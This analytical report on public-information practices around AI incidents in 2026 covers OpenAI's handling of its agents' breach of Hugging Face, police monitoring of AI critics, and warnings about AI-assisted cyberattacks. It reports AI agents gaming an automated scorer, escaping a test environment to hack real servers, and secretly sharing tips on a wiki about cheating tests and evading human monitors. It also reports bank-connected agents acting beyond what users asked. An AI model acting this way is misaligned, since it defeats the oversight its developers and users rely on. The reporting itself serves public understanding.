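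New York's law could not have applied in July because it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required companies to disclose each "safety incident" within 72 hours (Willkie, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended law in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

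Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, says the original version would have covered the breach. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), he blames lobbying by OpenAI, the investment firm a16z and Bloomberg for a final version that "allows companies to hide events like this". San Francisco Public Press also argues that industry shaped the change, and that it left the two states' laws nearly the same in effect. Hochul's stated concerns led to a law much closer to California's, but the sequence of events does not show whether lobbying or a wish for consistent rules mattered more to her. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's financial regulator may consider further reporting requirements, so the change may not be final.

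In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A stricter law would also require OpenAI's competitors to report their failures.

A mandatory report might have added little in this case. SB 53 reports go to the state rather than the public, and Arnold and Llerena say the reports need to include little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI published more than that within a day of finding the connection. The gap in the law matters more for incidents that a company decides not to disclose.

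### What OpenAI held back

One such incident came to light in early September. For about two months in the spring and early summer, OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that company lawyers had pressured staff, which does not address the claim about executives.

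OpenAI said the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. In its 28 July update, it had said only that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach. That statement was consistent with the wiki episode but gave readers little reason to suspect it. European law may have been stricter, since the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the riskiest general-purpose models, usually within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

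OpenAI also decided what outsiders could investigate. It invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says the review covered 7 to 13 July, while Casar and Mission Local say the period began on 26 June. On either account, the review left out the first signs in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

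METR thanked OpenAI for about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and called the arrangement an excellent precedent. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for future access. After Fukushima, Japan's parliament appointed its own commission, which could ask how the operator and the government had performed.

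OpenAI had ordinary reasons to say little in July. When former insiders and safety researchers asked for more detail, the company replied that it would publish a report once its review was complete (Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Some caution was justified. OpenAI first said that the models had broken in to steal test answers, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer. The vendor whose software the agents had exploited also needed time to fix it.

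OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to limit what it published. The attorneys general had warned that it might have broken state and federal law, so any detail it published could become evidence. In the week after the disclosure, chief executive Sam Altman was in Washington pushing for a fast rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

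These reasons are enough to explain what OpenAI withheld. A company anxious to avoid public alarm also probably wouldn't have called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" or let its staff present worrying new details at a security conference in August. The silence about the wiki is harder to excuse, but embarrassment and legal risk explain it at least as well as fear of panic. Internal messages from those weeks would be better evidence, and the attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep records of earlier incidents.

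Staff may now be less willing to talk about incidents. In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company's handling of the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and denied leaking to the press. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The firings do not prove retaliation, but they could discourage the people most likely to notice the next failure from reporting it.

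### Alarm inside the industry

Some of the loudest alarm came from people who build these systems. By 29 July, staff at the largest AI companies had published an open letter urging the American government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up (ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026)). More than 1,000 people eventually signed, according to Mission Local. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which is apparently the same letter. The signatories feared the technology rather than the public, and they asked the government to restrain their own employers.

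Other companies worried that the government would overreact. On 24 July many of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged it not to ban open-weight models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). They had a commercial interest in the outcome, but they could point to a good example, since Hugging Face's investigation had depended on an open-weight model. Safety advocates answered that users can sometimes strip the safeguards from these models, and that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

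Legislators mostly asked for more information and stronger rules. Within days, two House members, one from each party, proposed a "kill switch" bill (Rep. Ted Lieu's office). In September, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

There is little evidence of how the wider public reacted. People who commented under Hugging Face's notice joked about the *Terminator* films, asked how small companies could defend themselves and wanted a way to receive future incident notices. They were mostly technical users and don't represent the public as a whole, but they were looking for information, as people did during the anthrax attacks.

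### Did OpenAI play the breach down or up?

Several critics thought OpenAI had understated what it had done. Its statement described a partnership with Hugging Face, a description the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called "a masterclass in branding and marketing". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared the company to a chemical firm boasting about the strength of a product that has just eaten through its container.

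Others suspected that OpenAI was exaggerating its models' power. One critic, Klingebiel, called the announcement "very good storytelling" in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, which argues that OpenAI gained by presenting its models as dangerous and itself as responsible. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear systems, told Booth that the test environment had never been truly sealed off. If so, the escape reflects OpenAI's precautions more, and the models' abilities less, than the company's phrase "highly isolated environment" suggested.

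The August reports mostly support the critics who thought OpenAI had said too little. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and some 700 of them had joined the attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. The known harm remained small, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. But the danger was real, not invented for marketing. Hugging Face had described the attack before OpenAI said anything, and Anthropic and Meta soon admitted that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

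## Police and federal monitoring of AI's opponents in 2026

Some police intelligence analysts were already worried about the public when the Hugging Face breach led officials in Washington to worry about AI models and the company that had lost control of them. In documents that leaked in 2026, analysts in Philadelphia treated angry posts about AI as signs of possible terrorism, and analysts in New York warned of protests that could turn into unrest. Of the AI cases, this one most closely resembles the fear of disorder that disaster researchers describe.

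Most of AI's opponents spoke at hearings, sued or voted. A few people turned to violence, so the police had some reason to look for threats. President Trump and his allies in Congress blamed China for the opposition but offered little evidence. Political interest explains their claim better than fear of unrest does.

### How people opposed AI

Most of the anger is about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI models run on. In a May 2026 Gallup poll quoted in PJ Media's *Law Enforcement Is Warning of 'Anti-Tech Extremism'* (2026), about seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area; 48% were strongly opposed and 7% were strongly in favour.

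Opponents object to electricity bills, water use, air pollution and secrecy. John (2026) writes in *Your Questions Answered*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that technology companies routinely use confidentiality agreements and private deals with local governments to push projects through. Tucson's city council rejected one project in August 2025 under pressure from residents. The same month, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a vast group of data centres planned beside a Civil War battlefield. Residents had sued, and the judge agreed that the county had not given proper public notice.

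On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Places where the question reached the ballot probably had more opposition than average, but the Gallup poll suggests they were not unusual.

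*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. The threats give police a reason to pay attention. The arrests are harder to interpret, because the residents may have been disorderly or the officials may have had little patience with critics.

The two best-documented attacks came in April 2026. On 6 April somebody fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers". Days later, according to prosecutors, a Texas man attacked the home of an AI company's chief executive with a petrol bomb while carrying a document that advocated violence against AI executives and investors. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data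 Center Challenge*, which describes both cases, cautions that two incidents do not show that a unified movement exists.

### What Philadelphia's analysts wrote

Four months before those attacks, on 4 December 2025, analysts at a police intelligence centre in Philadelphia wrote that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" data centres near the city, physically or by hacking. The centre is one of about 80 fusion centres, which American authorities set up after September 11 so that local, state and federal agencies could share intelligence.

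The assessment took up about three pages of a 13-page bulletin, which the centre marked "for official use only" and sent to police across the country. Sledge and Biddle (2026) made it public the following June in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

The evidence was thin. The analysts said they used online news articles, a journal article and Homeland Security reports based on public sources. They quoted an internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centres and mentioned others who discussed visiting the sites with explosives. But they also included a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. They admitted to "a lack of specific information" about plans to attack any site in the area and gave their assessment only "medium confidence".

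Police should read a post about taking explosives to a building, but the analysts did not clearly distinguish people who might do that from people who might hold a march. They warned that three planned data centres could become targets of future protests and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so this wording treats a lawful protest as a warning sign of terrorism.

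The bulletin gave nobody new powers, but it could affect how an officer who had read it behaved at a planning meeting, and few residents would have known why.

The centre did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such assessments are meant to provide awareness of possible threats, "not to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". He declined to discuss the report itself or say whether the monitoring continued. The newspaper could not independently verify the document (*Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could…*, 2026). Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, told the newspaper that the report demonised "community opposition" to data centres.

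Pennsylvania's officials had made a similar mistake before. In 2010 Governor Ed Rendell apologised because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for alarming reports on activist groups, including opponents of gas drilling.

### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

Analysts outside Philadelphia also monitored AI's opponents. WIRED's May 2026 article *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports by the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres. The best-known phrase in them, "anti-tech violent extremism", comes from the New York police's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. WIRED did not find it in any public Homeland Security or FBI guide to extremism, so it may not be a federal category.

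The New York analysts wrote that AI might create a "chaotic atmosphere" within five years, and that this could lead to "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest", especially in big cities. Before any such unrest had occurred, they told other officials what they thought the public might do. Most suspected cases of elite panic lack this kind of record.

The disaster studies do not cover a city where many people have lost their jobs to AI, so they do not show that the forecast is a disaster myth. Political anger and unemployment have led to riots before. The forecast's weakness is that it treats protest, unrest and terrorism as stages on one path, while the quoted passage gives no evidence of how often people move from one to the next.

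The same analysts worried about the Zizians, a small group obsessed with the danger that AI poses to humanity. Prosecutors have charged three members with murder. The analysts feared that the trial would spread "paranoid views regarding AI", including the belief that people must devote themselves to making a godlike AI obey human morality. But many researchers, and some AI companies, hold a milder version of that belief. The AI company employees who signed the July open letter calling for a slowdown could fit the description too.

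The Counter Extremism Project makes the best case for a new category. Hostility to technology is not a single ideology or organisation, so analysts who sort threats by ideology might miss someone like the gunman in Indianapolis. But a broader category also includes many more lawful critics. Police could leave some of them out by looking for signs that someone is preparing an attack, such as threats against a named person or attempts to buy explosives, whatever that person thinks of AI.

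Analysts in western Pennsylvania also warned that foreign states, criminals and environmental extremists might attack data centres. Boguslaw and Klippenstein's *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* (2026) reports that a new intelligence office in Congress had written about public grievances over AI. The FBI increased its contacts with the owners of data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026), and experts told a House subcommittee that the government should take the effects of an attack more seriously. Advising owners on locks, cameras and hacking is ordinary protective work and does not require watching critics.

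Reports from several agencies can also seem to confirm one another when they rely on the same material. Philadelphia's analysts used Homeland Security reports, then sent their own conclusions around the national network. Officials in New Orleans similarly gave rumours extra authority by repeating them in 2005.

WIRED links the monitoring to National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), President Trump's 2025 order on domestic terrorism, which it describes as an instruction to target people with beliefs such as "anti-capitalism". The memorandum's wording is narrower than that, and names those beliefs as common threads in political violence. But an analyst could easily read it as a reason to take an interest in an anti-capitalist website, and one of the Philadelphia bulletin's sources was a "Philadelphia-based anti-capitalist blog".

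### The claim that China was behind it

Politicians in Washington talked more about foreign influence than about riots. The table lists the main steps. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) describes most of them.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Senior Republicans on the House energy committee | Asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centres |
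| 10 June | Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate intelligence committee | Asked the Justice Department to investigate |
| 14 September | President Trump | Posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres |
| 16 September | Justice Department | Warned unregistered foreign agents that they could face prosecution |
| 19 September | President Trump | Posted that the government would look for "BAD" conduct, using existing criminal and civil law |

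Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", but the posts that Klippenstein quotes contain no evidence that China had organised the opposition.

Cotton was more specific. *Cotton to DOJ* (Yocom, 2026) reproduces part of his letter, which cites "alarming reports" of a network of foreign actors led by the Chinese Communist Party. His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing groups in the United States. Cotton claimed the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of groups that had spent years criticising American AI projects. He told Fox News that China wanted to "kneecap our processing power to win the AI race".

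China would plausibly benefit if America built fewer data centres, and it may well support people who oppose them. But Cotton himself complained that the Justice Department had not charged anyone in the network under the foreign agents law. *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026) later reported that a grand jury was investigating Singham's funding of activism. The report relied on one unnamed source, and an investigation does not establish guilt. Even if China paid some of these groups, they could hardly account for the opposition of seven in ten Americans, many of whom have direct reasons to object to a data centre near their homes.

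The Justice Department's warning is weaker evidence of a campaign against AI's critics than Klippenstein's headline suggests. It reminded the public of two existing laws. The law firm Wiley explains in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) that the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work for foreign governments, companies or individuals to register and disclose that work. The second, section 951 of the federal criminal code, punishes agents of foreign governments who do not notify the attorney general. Prosecutors usually apply it to conduct resembling espionage.

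None of the passages that Wiley quotes mentions AI. Klippenstein acknowledges that the department named no particular protests, and he infers the target from Trump's posts two days earlier. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) treats the same warning as an attack on people protesting the war with Iran and the blockade of Cuba, but the warning is vague and both readings are guesses.

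The law is narrower than the warning may have suggested. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, FARA's duties apply to an "agent of a foreign principal", meaning someone who acts at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. A resident who opposes a data centre does not have to register just because China wants the same outcome.

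Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* describes a Justice Department memo of February 2025 that limited criminal charges under foreign-agent laws to conduct like traditional espionage. But later that year NSPM-7 directed FBI-led task forces to pursue FARA charges against organisations and certain individuals who support domestic terrorism, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). If officials also describe protests against data centres as extremism, a campaign group with a foreign donor would have reason to fear such charges.

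A warning can also discourage people the law does not cover. Someone who reads about "criminal liability" and "public demonstrations" may stay home from a protest rather than pay a lawyer to explain what the law means by "agent".

### Lobbying for information sharing

In November, *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reported that AI industry groups had spent months asking the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that dams, nuclear plants and hospitals have. Boguslaw writes that the designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about American citizens. Unnamed sources told him that its main effect would be more surveillance of individual critics.

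The evidence for that last claim is weak. Boguslaw relies mainly on a 20-page report that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August. The group has often campaigned for stricter rules on AI companies, so it is an odd example of industry lobbying. The group argues that AI deserves its own category because so many other critical sectors now depend on it. That is reasonable, because a successful attack on a data centre could interrupt services at a hospital or bank far away.

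The risk depends on what the companies would share. Details of an attempted break-in help other companies defend themselves and need not identify any member of the public. Sharing a list of a company's critics, or their conversations with its chatbot, would be far more intrusive and would rarely help to stop an attack. A law or presidential order could allow companies to share details of break-ins but forbid them to share information about critics, but "threat information" is vague enough to cover both.

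### Fear, threat assessment or interest

Much of the reporting on this monitoring, including the WIRED story, comes from Boguslaw, a freelance journalist who is openly critical of the practice. Readers have seen only a small part of the 1,000 pages behind that story, and the rest may include careful reports that distinguish protest from violence.

In the public record, fear of unrest is clearest among the New York analysts. Ordinary threat assessment explains part of the Philadelphia bulletin, since arson and explosives are proper subjects for the police. The April attacks also suggest that the analysts were right to expect some violence, though both attackers chose homes in other states rather than data centres in Philadelphia. Institutional interest may also have contributed, because fusion centres exist to report threats and an analyst who misses an attack will face more criticism than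 one who exaggerates the threat from a meme. Tierney makes a similar argument about organisations that benefit from disaster myths.

Politics and money explain the White House's position better than elite panic does. The administration had made building data centres a priority, and Trump's posts came seven weeks before the elections. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, complained in July that politicians were "banning new data centers" and said this was how to lose the AI race. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who supports Trump and plans a $100 billion data centre in Utah, had also lobbied the administration. These men seem to have feared that the public would block the projects by lawful means. The November results showed that this fear was justified, whereas the theory of elite panic describes a mistaken fear.

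Canada had a similar dispute over oil. In January 2014, Royal Canadian Mounted Police intelligence analysts described a growing "anti-Canada petroleum movement" made up of peaceful activists, militants and violent extremists. Politicians there also blamed foreign money. A public inquiry set up by Alberta's government in 2019 found that foreign donors had supported campaigns against the province's oil industry, but it did not find wrongdoing by any group. The inquiry at least tested the accusation and published the result, which nobody has yet done for the claims about China and data centres.

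In January 2020 The Guardian revealed that counter-terrorism police in south-east England had included Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, in a guide to extremist ideologies. The police admitted the mistake and withdrew the guide.

### Monitoring in an AI emergency

A serious AI emergency would produce many more angry posts. If a system failure cut off payments or a company lost control of a model, people who had never thought about data centres might write that somebody should burn them down. Analysts who count such posts would think the threat was rising, even if the number of people planning an attack had not changed.

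Automated monitoring could make this worse. Reason reports that documents show the FBI looking for AI tools to flag Americans before they act. Suppose a million people post angrily about AI and ten of them are planning violence. A tool that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 10,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,100 false leads for every real one. Investigators could narrow the list by checking for other evidence, but in an emergency they would have less time to do so and more reason to keep everyone on it.

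Companies would also hold useful records, and investigators urgently looking for attackers could end up searching customers' conversations, much as police in Singapore gained access to contact-tracing data. If officials suspected a foreign state had caused the emergency, they could more easily present criticism of their response as helping an enemy.

American law sets limits, and declaring an emergency does not suspend the First Amendment. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to cause it imminently and are likely to succeed. Expressing a vague wish to see data centres burn would usually be protected, but seriously threatening a particular person would not. Under federal rules, police intelligence databases that receive certain federal grants may hold information on the political views of a person or group only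 if it relates directly to a crime and there is reasonable suspicion that the person or group is involved.

These rules restrict punishing people and keeping records on them more than reading what they post. Analysts are allowed to look at public posts, and a bulletin that names nobody may fall outside the database rule. The privacy policy of the Philadelphia centre, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, provides for a privacy officer and penalties for breaking the rules, but its analysts still listed disruptive protest as a sign of extremism.

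People who object to monitoring also find it hard to sue. In the late 1960s the US Army collected information on civilian protesters after the government had called on troops to help control riots. Some of the people it watched sued, arguing that the surveillance discouraged free speech. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue merely because they felt discouraged, and would have to show a more specific harm. Somebody who appears in a confidential bulletin will seldom be able to show such harm, or even know that the bulletin exists.

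## The AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026: open warnings

Philadelphia's analysts kept their bulletin about AI's critics within the police. By contrast, when hackers began using AI agents on a large scale in autumn 2026, authorities in Britain, Japan and the United States published what they knew and told organisations how to protect themselves. There is no sign that any of them held back a warning for fear of alarming people.

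The open warnings are the best counter-example to elite panic among the AI cases, but a limited one, because the agencies were mostly warning people who run computer systems about weaknesses those people already knew how to fix.

### A rise in ordinary break-ins

The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let an AI model run hacking tools, store the results and choose its next step. Security testers designed them to check their clients' defences. The best known, ARTEX, came out as free software in July 2026, and according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers were misusing it within weeks.

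*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without saying where to look. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and used an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a database through a website. Web developers have known about such flaws for more than 20 years.

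On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) wrote the agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes their view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. That judgement covers only attacks that somebody noticed. The current tools are noisy and so easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier.

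Japan has the best data on the attacks. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. It received 303 in the whole of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate rose about fivefold. Breaches since April had exposed the data of about 260 million people, a total twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

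These figures count breaches of every kind, and the regulator cannot say how many involved AI. They leave out banks and telecoms companies, so the true total is higher. One attack on a cloud provider can also produce reports from many customers, so the number of attacks may have grown more slowly than the number of reports.

### How long the authorities waited

The table compares when each kind of activity began, by the authorities' own later dating, with when they told the public.

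| Authority and subject | Activity began or rose | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's privacy regulator, data breaches | July | By 31 October |
| FBI, misuse of ARTEX | August or earlier | 13 November |
| NCSC, AI-assisted attacks | September | 24 November |
| FBI, AI-assisted campaigns in general | October or earlier | 5 December |

The agencies worked out the starting dates afterwards, by comparing incidents, which helps explain gaps of one to four months when an attack can take 90 minutes. In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This was still largely true on 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC dated the rise to September.

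The NCSC warned people before it had that evidence. It had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, said the change was months away rather than years. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. An agency afraid of causing alarm would hardly have predicted a record rise in attacks before it could show that one had started.

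The FBI's delay over ARTEX is harder to judge. The program disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October, five weeks before the FBI's first alert. ThreatRoundup reports 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, nine in ten of which first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but an alert in September would still have reached defenders before most of the panels appeared. The FBI may not have understood the pattern by then, or may have worried about advertising the tool. Either explanation is more likely than a fear of public panic, since the alert was a technical document for network administrators.

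Japan's government was much more open about the attacks than it had been about radiation in 2011. Companies must report a breach within three to five days, and in October the regulator released preliminary figures from these reports for the first time. On 12 October, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the ruling party as speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space". Minoru Kihara, who holds the post Yukio Edano held during the Fukushima accident, told reporters on 30 October that large leaks were increasing rapidly and promised emergency countermeasures. The experts cited in News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* blamed slow decisions in the attacked organisations for letting the damage spread.

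### Were the warnings specific enough?

An organisation with technical staff could act on the warnings. On 5 November Japan's national cyber office told businesses that attackers were probably using AI, and listed 23 examples of protective measures, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い* (2026) ("Attacks Very Likely to Be Using AI"). The FBI's more detailed warning of 5 December listed 102 internet addresses and the traces that ARTEX leaves behind, according to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026). The FBI also advised organisations to isolate infected machines automatically and to have a person approve payments. An administrator could block the addresses and search old records for them the same day, although attackers can soon move to new ones.

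The FBI did not name the victims or say how many attacks had occurred. Readers could protect themselves without these details, but they couldn't tell how worried to be. Investigators often have good reasons to withhold names. The bureau may also have been embarrassed, since in late November The Record listed a report that the FBI was facing its second data breach involving the National Crime Information Center, its database for police forces.

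Some of the FBI's wording was also confusing. It wrote of "SI-enabled campaigns" because a Trump administration order tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The tools were fast and cheap, but people still chose the targets. A reader who did not know about the order might think that something far cleverer than a human was breaking into police computers.

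Ordinary people got less help. Skinner repeats the usual advice to update devices, use a different password for each account and turn on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. These steps are worth taking, but they would not have kept a customer's data safe when hackers broke into a shop's database, as happened to many people in Japan.

Following the advice also takes staff and money. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that by December some companies were doing so because they could not cope with the rise in attacks, though others in the industry disagreed that capacity was short. If capacity was short, a hospital without its own specialists could have been much less able than a large bank to act on the same warning. Repairs also carried a risk. Johnson writes that the rush to fix flaws found by AI seems to have contributed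 to outages in the United States that autumn.

### What the banks planned and what they told customers

The large American banks did more in private. Mills (2026) reported on 23 October, in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, that they were preparing for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. Since taking part in early tests of Claude Mythos, they had worked on plans to protect accounts, keep operating and reassure customers after a large attack. Mills points out that the law requires such planning in critical industries, so it does not show that bankers were panicking.

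A plan to reassure customers could still involve misleading them, and the public does not know what the banks intend to say. Their statements in October were mostly sound. Some customers had given their passwords to AI agents, and some agents appeared to have done things nobody had asked for. JPMorgan told customers never to share passwords "with any person or thing", and it and other banks moved to block the agents.

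The banks also said that they had seen no rogue agents and no hack affecting customers' money. The first claim depends on what "rogue" means. If an agent logs in with a customer's password and then misbehaves, the bank may consider it authorised even though the customer might well call it rogue.

In September, after a week of dire public warnings about AI, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America and Mark Wiedman of PNC had already called for calm. They acknowledged the alarm and said their banks were working to control the risks (Place, 2026, *BofA and PNC respond to rising AI fears*). Their response resembles the over-reassurance that Sandman and Lanard call "panic panic", except that neither man denied the danger. They also had a commercial reason to want less alarm. Two weeks later, *Tech leaders say AI could end humanity. Banks still love it* (Place, 2026) found that banks were as enthusiastic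 about AI as ever, while the public had soured on it. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, was blunter in October, when he said that agents might not act properly on their users' behalf and that nobody could stop the technology.

The bankers may also have been thinking of a run on deposits. One economist had suggested in September that AI agents might cause one by moving their users' cash to accounts that pay more interest. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make such a run unlikely any time soon.

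### How people reacted

Mills, Skinner and Johnson mention no withdrawals, buying rushes or disorder, but none of them was looking for any. Weekly figures for bank deposits, cash machine withdrawals and shop sales would be much better evidence. Mills does describe a political reaction. News of the agents in bank accounts led Senators Bernie Sanders and Mark Warner and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who agree on little else, to call for regulation. David Sacks replied that it was "irresponsible" to confuse agents that customers had authorised with cyberattacks.

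Some of the most alarming warnings came from the technology industry. In October, researchers found serious flaws in a programming language that runs millions of websites. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, posted "code red" and quoted an Anthropic security employee who expected things to get "a lot worse before they get better".

Even if data confirmed that the public stayed calm, that would be weak evidence of how people would behave in a worse emergency. Payments still worked that autumn, and most people had no reason to leave home or stock up.

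### Why openness was easy

The hazard was familiar, so officials only had to explain that it was arriving faster, and they could tell people what to do about it. Officials have less reason to expect people to do something foolish when people can act on a warning. The agencies also had established ways of publishing, and responsibility was clearer than it had been for Japan's radiation forecasts. The NCSC issues an annual review, the FBI has a website for alerts and crime reports, and Japanese companies were already sending their breach reports to one regulator.

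Blame probably mattered too. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributed Britain's exposure to "tech on the cheap", which put the fault on organisations that had neglected their systems, so warning people did the agency little harm. It may even have helped, because the NCSC was calling for urgent investment in resilience, and an agency that fights hackers becomes more important when people worry about hacking. Tierney blames institutional interest for the persistence of disaster myths, but in this case the same interest favoured telling the public about a real threat.

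It is also unclear how much fear of the public these officials had to overcome, because nobody has published what the NCSC or the FBI expected people to do in 2026. The officials may have thought people would stay calm, or hardly thought about it, since their readers were mainly businesses. The case shows that authorities can warn openly about AI, but not that they would do so if they expected a run on the banks.

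### What a less familiar emergency would change

Advice to fix known weaknesses doesn't help against weaknesses nobody has found yet. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risks. Two AI models had just beaten the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the test contained no deliberately planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC still advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. But a hospital or a payment company would stop working if it disconnected too many systems.

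Publishing details would also be more dangerous. Naming ARTEX told attackers little because it was already public. If officials learned of a flaw that had no fix, they could say which services were at risk but not why, so they would have to ask for more trust.

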